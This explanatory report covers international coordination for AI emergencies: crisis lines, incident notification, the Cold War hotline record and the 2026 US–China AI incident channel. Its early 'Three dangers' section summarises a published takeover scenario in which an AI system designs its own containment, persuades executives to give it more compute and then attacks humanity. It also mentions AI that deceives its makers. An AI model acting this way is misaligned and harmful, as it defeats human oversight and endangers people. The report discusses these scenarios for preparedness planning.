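# International coordination capacity built before AI crises

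## What is to be built, and the argument for building it early

Coordination capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) is the standing staff, procedures, equipment and agreements that let states act together on a danger from AI. Governments have long kept such arrangements for nuclear weapons, reactor accidents and epidemics, and in the past few years they have begun to build some for AI. Some scientists and policy researchers argue that states should build much more of this capacity now, before an emergency forces them to, and that it would be useful in several quite different kinds of emergency.

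### Four mechanisms

Most of the proposals are versions of four mechanisms. A crisis line is a staffed, tested communication link between governments, over which officials can ask within minutes what a rival's AI system is doing and whether anyone ordered it. Incident notification means telling another state about an AI incident under agreed rules on what to report, who reports it and how soon. A shared testing body is an institute or network through which several states test AI models by common methods, so that governments can interpret one another's results. Verification research develops ways to check that parties to an agreement are doing what they declared, for instance that a data centre is not training a forbidden model.

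An AI incident here means a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour threatens serious harm. A government can tell other states only about incidents it knows of, so notification between states depends on reporting within them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) therefore begins with domestic reporting. An AI company would quickly report any incident it discovers to a government agency, which would coordinate containment if necessary. The proposal is modelled on nuclear power regulation in the United States, where a plant operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity.

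### Three dangers

The case for building early has to hold for at least three dangers, which differ in how fast they develop and whether anyone intends harm.

In a fast takeover, AI systems gain decisive power within hours to months, before institutions can adapt. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one such scenario. A company has a model that speeds up its AI research tenfold. Managers fear a less careful competitor, so they hand the model most of the research. Fewer and fewer staff understand the experiments, and earlier versions of the system designed most of the security meant to contain the current one. After a few days to a few months, the system has far surpassed the best human scientists. It persuades executives to give it more computing power and wider deployment, and once it has enough of both, it attacks humanity, perhaps with an engineered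 pandemic. In this scenario, no government, not even the company's own, is certain to notice in time.

Gradual loss of control has no such climax. People lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step. Suppose banks let AI systems decide on loans because the systems do it better, and firms with human managers then lose ground to firms without them. Ministries come to rely on AI to draft budgets and laws that no official has time to read through. Elections still take place on schedule, but twenty years later ministers sign what the systems prepare, and nobody remembers how to run the country otherwise. None of these steps would count as an AI incident. Wasil and colleagues mention a similar scenario only in a footnote, where AI systems spread through the economy until they hold vast resources.

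Multipolar conflict is conflict between several states or other actors that each have advanced AI, and it can happen even when the AI works exactly as its owners intend. A government that learns a rival will soon have a system able to undermine its nuclear deterrent might consider striking while the deterrent still works. Two governments might also fight over the supply of AI chips, and Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is located, is the obvious flashpoint. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could also start a conflict, because whoever copies the weights can run the model. A state that stole the weights of a rival's system capable of military research would quickly gain much of the rival's advantage.

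One of these dangers can lead to another. A thief might run a stolen model without safeguards and lose control of it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI system seeking power might begin by provoking a war between great powers.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument took its present shape in 2024, largely in two texts. One is a statement from the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists. According to the IDAIS page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, this meeting took place in Venice in September 2024. The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute hosted it. The statement did not bind any government. Its signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao),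 as well as the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories warned of catastrophic risks that "could arrive at any time". They asked states to agree on preparations whatever the timescale of AI development, and made three proposals:

- Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions. National AI safety authorities would meet under an international body and commit to registering models, disclosing information, reporting incidents and drawing up contingency plans. They would also set tripwires, or triggers: conditions agreed in advance that oblige or permit a defined action. The body might later back these rules with penalties, such as shutting states that ignore them out of markets.
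- A Safety Assurance Framework. Before deploying a model whose capabilities exceed set thresholds, its developer would have to present a quantitative case that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the case, and monitoring would continue after release.
- Independent Global AI Safety and Verification Research. Governments and philanthropists would fund methods for checking what developers claim about their models and, in time, what other states claim, including their declarations of large training runs. Candidate methods range from outside audits to mechanisms built into AI chips.

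The statement names incident notification and verification research. Shared testing appears less directly, in a call to fund the national AI safety institutes and in the work of the proposed international body. The statement does not include a crisis line.

That element is more explicit in the paper by Wasil and colleagues, although the paper is mainly about the United States government. Nine of its ten summary recommendations are domestic, and the "hotlines" among them are tip lines for worried employees of AI companies. The tenth calls for unofficial talks between countries, agreed red lines (capabilities or uses that states prohibit), and infrastructure for governments to send each other urgent warnings about AI.

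The paper's larger contribution is its method of reasoning, which planners for terrorism and pandemics also use. They take plausible scenarios, even when they don't know the odds of each, and ask whether officials would detect the threat, escalate the news to someone with power, and respond in time. Wasil and colleagues found gaps at each step. A junior official might not know whom to tell about an alarming report, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research matters to national security. The person who receives a message over a crisis line might not understand its importance either, which is one reason advocates want trained people in place as well as equipment.

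At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, IDAIS participants focused on AI systems that deceive their makers, and called for red lines that states can verify and an international body to coordinate standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how China, the European Union and the United States separately arrived at similar tools, including tiered response protocols and rapid incident reporting. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that states can soon cooperate on incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risks, because neither requires them to reveal sensitive details. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in the month that paper appeared, ABC News reported in *China and the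 US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, was narrower and more urgent. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news page, carries the English text. The participants expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and judged some damage likely because "preparation has lagged". They wanted governments and developers to agree on a legal compact setting capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release. Their general conclusion restates the Venice position: "Preparing before capabilities emerge, rather than after, must now be the default posture."

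### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the reasoning is this:

1. Nobody knows which of the dangers will come.
2. Some functions, such as warning another government or testing a model, are useful in more than one of them.
3. The mechanisms that perform these functions take years to build.
4. States cannot improvise them under pressure.
5. They cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

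Therefore states should build them now.

Uncertainty about the danger is the easiest premise to defend. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that expert forecasts of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude. The premise would be weaker if forecasters had a good record or if early signs pointed clearly to one danger. The London participants already rank cyberattacks as the top near-term threat, ahead of biological misuse. Neither is one of the three dangers above. If their ranking holds, some money might be better spent on hardening power grids and hospitals than on capacity meant to serve every scenario.

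The argument for building early depends mostly on the same functions being useful across different dangers, and there is at least a pilot study of this. Mengesha and colleagues considered four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. Within each class, they collected scenarios that differed as much as possible along three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then rated government capabilities against each scenario, asking among other things whether a capability would help and whether using it would do damage elsewhere. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under nearly every decision rule they tried.

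The result was different under one rule, which counted only capabilities that would stop the chain of events outright. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. This suggests that coordination often helps but rarely decides the outcome. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitutes. Missing any one of them would make the response fail, so a crisis line alone would achieve little in those scenarios.

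The evidence is thin. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. It also preferred scenarios with clear trigger events, which tends to leave out gradual loss of control, and its four classes did not include conflict between states. A fuller study that covered those two dangers and found little overlap in what they require would refute the premise.

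Neither the Venice signatories nor Wasil and colleagues give a figure for lead time, the time between starting work on a mechanism and being able to rely on it. A mechanism that states could depend on within months would be evidence against the premise that this takes years, and the main testing network did start quickly. According to *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, governments issued a statement of intent in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco on 20 November. After that meeting, the network still had to produce test results that one government would act on because another had produced them, and if the premise is right, this is the stage that takes years.

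States that negotiate slowly in peacetime might still move quickly in a crisis. Negotiators may take years over an agreement because nobody is pressing them, and some observers hold that only a crisis brings states to agree at all. The claim about improvisation therefore needs separate evidence. Part of it comes from the takeover scenario by Wasil and colleagues, in which the government has to halt development, secure the model's weights and assemble its experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, raters judged that governments could not use most capabilities in time without preparation. The exceptions were several capabilities in the biological and cyber scenarios, where existing agencies could step in. The best evidence against this claim would be a real emergency in which rival governments set up a working link or joint body while it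 was still unfolding.

A mechanism is worth its cost only if that cost is below *p × r × H*, where *H* is the harm a catastrophe would do, *p* is the probability that it occurs, and *r* is the share of the harm that the mechanism would avert. Comparing the cost with *H* alone makes almost any mechanism look cheap. With invented figures of one trillion dollars for *H* and 1 percent each for *p* and *r*, the limit is 100 million dollars. That would probably cover a crisis line, but it would not cover verification research on the scale the Venice signatories wanted, with funds for safety and verification growing to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. High budgets would therefore count against the premise, as would evidence that *r* is close to zero.

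The last three premises may also be true of different mechanisms, so the conclusion could hold for some mechanisms and not others. A telephone link is cheap, but it is probably also the easiest of the four to set up in a hurry. The case for starting early is strongest for verification research, but that is likely to be the most expensive.

### Three objections

The first objection is that an institution ties its plans, staff and exercises to one expected emergency, which leaves it unready for a different one. The second is that a crisis line or a testing network may persuade governments that the danger is under control, so that they put off stronger measures such as limits on development. The third is capability leakage, in which cooperation may give a rival knowledge or access that makes its AI stronger or more dangerous.

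## The Moscow–Washington hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The best-known crisis line in the world connects Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which their messages had travelled dangerously slowly. Since 1988 they have also exchanged notices about missile tests and inspections through a second channel, which links their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The record of both channels shows how rival states use such links and how often they communicate another way.

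### Slow messages in October 1962

On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a letter of nearly 3,000 words proposing a way to end it. The letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff had to translate it, encipher it and telegraph it in sections, which the State Department then deciphered. The first section arrived at around 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at around 9 p.m., more than eleven hours after the letter reached the embassy. Before Kennedy answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second, tougher letter demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

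Soviet diplomats had similar trouble. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his staff handed their coded reports to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle and could only hope that he didn't stop on the way.

So the leaders improvised. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his acceptance of the settlement read out on Radio Moscow because a broadcast would reach Kennedy sooner than a telegram. The withdrawal of the missiles from Turkey was secret and could not be broadcast. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had offered it to Dobrynin in person the evening before. The two rivals found workable channels within days, which counts against the premise that states cannot improvise under pressure. But they came close to war in the meantime, and the president's advisers spent much of 27 October guessing which of Khrushchev's two letters stated the real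 Soviet position.

Strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, had suggested a direct link before the Cuban missile crisis, but neither government had built one. The United States proposed one at the Geneva disarmament talks in December 1962. The two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 and exchanged the first test messages on 30 August. Washington sent "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back", and Moscow replied with a poetic description of the setting sun.

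The hotline went from proposal to operation in under nine months, and began operating ten weeks after the agreement was signed. It needed little more than cable circuits and teleprinters, which already existed. The case supports the view that states act only after a scare better than it supports the view that coordination mechanisms take years to build.

### How the link was designed

The memorandum imposes few obligations. Each government must keep the link working continuously on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and said it was meant to reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

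The 1963 hotline carried only text, although films show it as a red telephone. A written message leaves a record, gives the reader time to think, and avoids relying on an interpreter, who can get a phrase or a tone wrong under stress. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message and could check the original if a word looked odd. A standard teleprinter of the period printed about 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 would have taken about 45 minutes to send.

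The main circuit was a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The memorandum's annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, provided for a switch to radio if the cable failed. The cable failed more than once, including when a bulldozer cut it near Copenhagen and when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

The designers also had to protect the messages without exposing either side's codes. They chose a commercial Norwegian cipher machine that used each key tape only once. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages, and its embassy delivered copies to the other end. Neither side learned anything about the other's secret cipher equipment. This is a limited answer to the worry about capability leakage, because a crisis line can run on technology that both sides already have.

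The American terminal is in the Pentagon, where officers and translators staff it around the clock. The two sides test the link every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. American operators have sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual as tests, and Soviet operators sent Chekhov. The Americans avoid anything the Russians could take as an insult, including *Winnie-the-Pooh*, since the bear is a Russian symbol.

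Later upgrades took longer to set up than the original hotline. In September 1971, the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, which did not enter service until 1978. Under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, the United States provided one circuit through the Intelsat system and the Soviet Union provided the other through its Molniya II satellites, so neither depended entirely on the other's equipment. A later agreement, Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984), added facsimile, which let the leaders exchange maps, charts and drawings. E-mail replaced the older equipment in 2008.

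### What leaders sent over the hotline

The hotline carried its first crisis message on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, recalled his surprise when a duty officer telephoned to ask what to tell Kosygin. The line ended in the Pentagon. It had been tested hourly for almost four years, but apparently nobody had practised connecting it to the White House, and McNamara had to order the connection.

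President Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages during the war. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet warships nearby might have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to inform the others concerned. The message reached Moscow within minutes, and about an hour later Kosygin answered that he had passed it to Egypt.

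Two days later, Kosygin used the same link to warn that unless Israeli troops advancing into Syria stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was in the White House that morning, had the Russian text checked to confirm that it contained the word "military", which it did. Johnson moved the American Sixth Fleet closer to Syria and, within about an hour, sent a calm reply saying that he was pressing Israel to stop. A ceasefire took hold that day. By then Israel had captured the Golan Heights, so it is hard to credit the messages with ending the war.

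The gravest Soviet warning of the 1973 war between Israel, Egypt and Syria came over an ordinary telephone, although popular accounts often say it came over the hotline. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and President Nixon had replied the same way. The next evening, Dobrynin read Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, the warning that Moscow might act alone. American officials put their forces on a higher nuclear alert around midnight without using the hotline to explain why, and sent a written reply to the Soviet embassy before dawn. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who interviewed former Soviet officials for *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), concluded that the alert had surprised and puzzled the Soviet leadership, which had not intended to send troops. The hotline was working and was meant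 for this sort of misunderstanding, but both sides bypassed it because Kissinger and Dobrynin were used to dealing with each other.

On 28 December 1979, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan and killed its president, Jimmy Carter wrote to Brezhnev over the hotline that the invasion was a clear threat to peace. Brezhnev answered the next day that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter said publicly that this was untrue, and the troops stayed for nine years.

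The message about the *Liberty* is the strongest evidence for a crisis line. Washington knew something that Moscow could not see, and both governments had reason to want Moscow to understand it quickly. A message about a runaway AI system might be similar. One government would tell the other that the system was its own, that it had not ordered what the system was doing, and that the system was not aimed at the other country. In 1979, by contrast, each government already understood what the other was doing, and a faster message made no difference.

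### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The second channel took far longer to set up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), members of Congress first proposed an American centre in 1982, and the Reagan administration established it in 1987. The senators behind the idea, led by Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted American and Soviet officials not only to exchange notices but to work together on dangers such as a nuclear weapon in terrorist hands. Some critics feared that Moscow would use this for espionage and disinformation. The agreement of September 1987 instead provided for one centre in each capital, staffed by that country's own officials, and kept crisis management out of their work. The centres opened in 1988.

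Most of their messages follow a fixed format. A May 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. Another agreement requires notice of large strategic exercises. Arms control treaties added notices of inspections, weapon movements and changes in stockpiles. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day.

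The American centre also serves many other governments. The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) counted over 55 partners and described a watch of diplomats, civil servants and technicians on duty around the clock, all year. A later page, the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, says that its officers translate and transmit notices in six languages, which do not include Chinese. The director comes from the State Department and the deputy is a senior military officer. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest adapting this arrangement for AI, with the deputy coming from the government's AI testing centre.

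In June 2013, presidents Obama and Putin agreed that the centres could also carry messages about cyber incidents that appeared to come from the other country's territory. They added a direct voice line between senior security officials and regular exchanges between the two countries' computer emergency teams. Adding cyber incidents to the centres' work required few new resources because the circuits, translators and watch officers were already there.

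The best-known use of the cyber channel came on 31 October 2016, about a week before the American presidential election. According to press reports based on American officials, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against further interference and to say that international law applied in cyberspace. The head of the CIA had already raised the matter with his Russian counterpart in August, and Obama had confronted Putin in person in September. American officials saw no large attack on voting systems on election day, but nobody has shown that the message was the reason, and by then Russia had already carried out much of its operation by leaking stolen e-mails. The episode shows that a nuclear channel can carry a message about software, but it gives no reason to think that a state will stop a deliberate operation because it received a complaint through that channel.

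### Whether the links still work in 2026

Much of the treaty system behind this traffic has ended. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally.

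Both links have outlived it, according to the officials responsible for them. In June 2026, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the hotlines between the two countries still worked and that Moscow had no plans to dismantle the agreements on missile launches and major exercises (Куницына, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). The Congressional Research Service noted in November 2026 that Russian officials remained committed to launch notices and crisis communication. In the United States, House members introduced *H.R. 8086* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would write the American centre into law and require it to keep a linguist for Russian and Mandarin on duty at all times.

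The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the hotline nor the centres arose as part of a formal treaty. This is probably one reason they survived. When New START lapsed, the notices it required lapsed with it, but the centres and the 1988 launch agreement did not depend on the treaty.

Moscow's interest in new rules has limits. In August 2026, the United States and 40 other states called for at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry criticised the appeal. Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reported that Russia did not consider the appeal addressed to it. This does not necessarily mean that Russia is abandoning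 the notices it already owes Washington.

### Does routine traffic matter more than emergencies?

Karson and Koh want an AI channel to handle regular non-emergency exchanges so that it works when an emergency comes. The record of the links between Russia and the United States supports part of this advice.

The best case for the risk reduction centres comes from November 2024. At a tense point in the war in Ukraine, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use. The next day, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and American sensors would have picked up the launch. Peskov said that Moscow had sent an automatic notice through its risk reduction centre thirty minutes beforehand, although it had no duty to do so, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had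 received a short warning. A notice between duty officers has few political consequences, whereas a call between presidents is a political act that a leader may refuse to show displeasure, much as Beijing has left American calls unanswered.

Routine notices can also prevent emergencies, so for missile launches the routine and emergency functions are hard to separate. A Russian commentator explained to TASS, a Russian state news agency, that advance notice lets early-warning crews track a test launch without mistaking it for an attack. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia through diplomatic channels, but the information did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

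The hotline is evidence that a channel can be usable without routine business. The Americans designed it for emergencies and wrote, in an account of its purpose in FAS's archive, that use for other matters should not degrade its effectiveness. It carried little except tests and greetings for almost four years, and then worked on the first morning of a war. The connection from the Pentagon to the president failed that morning, but neither test messages nor daily launch notices would have exercised it. Traffic between the centres also fell sharply after 2023, yet they delivered the Oreshnik notice. Constant staffing and regular tests seem to be enough to keep a link open, but getting a message to people with the authority to act on it requires exercises that include them.

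Governments would also have trouble finding suitable routine messages to send over an AI channel. Both sides schedule missile tests in advance, and each can check the other's notices against its own radar and satellite data. The nearest equivalents in AI are planned training runs and model releases, but a government cannot observe a rival's training run by satellite, so it would have less reason to believe a notice about one.

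## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a telephone line between their defence ministries since 2008. China has left both unused in several crises. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to add a channel for AI incidents, but they have published little about how it will work. For now, the record of the older lines is the best evidence of whether officials would use the new one.

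### The record of the older lines

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The American government said it had picked the wrong building from outdated maps. Calls to Beijing over the new hotline went unanswered, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. President Jiang Zemin took a call from President Clinton a week later.

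In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. American calls over the hotline again went unanswered. China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days while diplomats negotiated the wording of an American letter of regret.

Another weakness of the defence line is that callers must give 48 hours' notice, which makes it better suited to planned conversations than to emergencies. Its best-known success was a planned conversation, held after American officials learned in October 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the line to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

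In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest. Elmgren and Koh judge that the cancellations made the defence line unusable in practice, though China did not formally suspend it. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts that November.

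The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 has lasted better. Under it, officers from both sides meet regularly to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid collisions. They held a special meeting on Guam in September 2001 to talk about the Hainan collision, five months after the hotline had failed. China cancelled these talks too in August 2022, but they resumed in Honolulu in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes the maritime talks as its model and argues that the two countries can keep a dialogue going when its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow, and it offers both sides something of practical or strategic value. The maritime talks only partly support the case for a crisis line, though, because they deal with incidents afterwards and in general, not while one is happening.

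### Why Beijing does not answer

Elmgren and Koh see the silences as political signals. A government that is angry with Washington can show it by refusing a call, which does it less harm than sanctions or military moves would. China's conduct in 2022 fits this account well, since it publicly listed the cancelled talks among its countermeasures.

Chinese officials have given a different reason. After the balloon incident, the defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a call. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, the defence minister, Li Shangfu, argued that foreign warships and aircraft should avoid accidents by staying away from waters near China. On this view, a crisis line mainly helps the side that takes the risks, because it can patrol close to the Chinese coast and rely on a call if something goes wrong. Chinese officials and scholars have compared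 such lines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed.

A third explanation is that nobody in Beijing can answer. The Communist Party's leaders decide collectively how to respond to a serious crisis, and a minister or general who spoke to the Americans before the leaders had agreed on a position would be taking a personal risk. This best fits the crises of 1999 and 2001, when Chinese leaders began talking after some days. It does not explain why the military talks stayed suspended for more than a year after Pelosi's visit.

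Each explanation has a different implication for an AI channel. If silence is meant as a signal, notices between duty officers should help, as they have between Moscow and Washington. If the problem is slow decisions, the two sides could agree on forms in advance and authorise junior staff to use them. Neither measure would do much to answer the objection that a line protects reckless behaviour. Beijing could say that American companies are developing AI recklessly and want a channel for apologising afterwards.

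An AI channel may be better received. After the May 2026 summit, Xi Jinping said that the two sides should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels. Elmgren and Koh cautiously read this as a positive sign. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks that an AI alert system can work without strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. Lim and Kok (2026) quote him in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, but they also note that it is unclear how the new system would improve on the patchy record of the old lines.

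### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration held no second round. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

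Official interest revived in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations. Elmgren and Koh write that Mythos appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier models, leading to an executive order that strengthened government oversight of them. Mythos also worried Chinese experts on AI risk. China's 2025 national emergency plan already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

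This timing matters to Elmgren and Koh because Americans commonly fear that China will demand concessions in return for joining any new mechanism. They argue that the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried, since a government that needs the channel itself has less reason to use its participation as a bargaining chip.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two countries would set up an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably start within four to eight weeks. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

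The first session took place about eighteen weeks after the summit, rather than four to eight. Reuters reported on 21 July that a dialogue was planned. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. As late as 7 September, the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that the two sides were in touch about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026). The next day, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. China called the accusation groundless.

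The talks went ahead anyway, and on 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established. He added that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that a first AI dialogue had taken place as part of that round of trade talks. The White House published the agreement on the channel late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

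The United States and China agreed on the channel five days after Washington made its proposal public, which is faster than Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline. The 1963 hotline memorandum included a technical annex, but the United States and China have so far announced only an intention to set up their channel. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing.

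### The American and Chinese versions

Each government published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the passage on AI from each. The two passages match almost sentence for sentence, so officials probably negotiated the wording, but they differ in three ways.

The most obvious difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name. The American text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to use the new term. According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The difference does no harm if the term is just another word for AI. But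 researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read it that way might conclude that an accident with an ordinary military drone did not count as an SI incident.

The texts also differ on whether the dialogue already exists. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" it, while the Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it. Both referred to a "next exchange", which implies that the September session was the first.

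The White House promised this exchange "by" November, which a meeting in October would have satisfied, while Beijing promised it "in" November. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also gave November as the month of the next round in its bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026).

On 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that a narrow arrangement for safety warnings reflected American thinking, whereas China had long favoured a broader, multilateral approach. Guo replied that China wanted to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to the Russian agency Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Beijing seems to regard the US–China channel as one useful tool among several, and still wants global rules made elsewhere.

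The Chinese statement also said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces, ABC News reported. The AI channel would operate alongside a renewed military one, and neither government has explained which channel they should use to report an incident involving a military AI system.

### The November meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain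 Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, neither government had announced a date for a separate AI session.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

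Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he also described the agreement more narrowly in the same interview, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets, but the narrower one might not. Both go further than the Lima understanding of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

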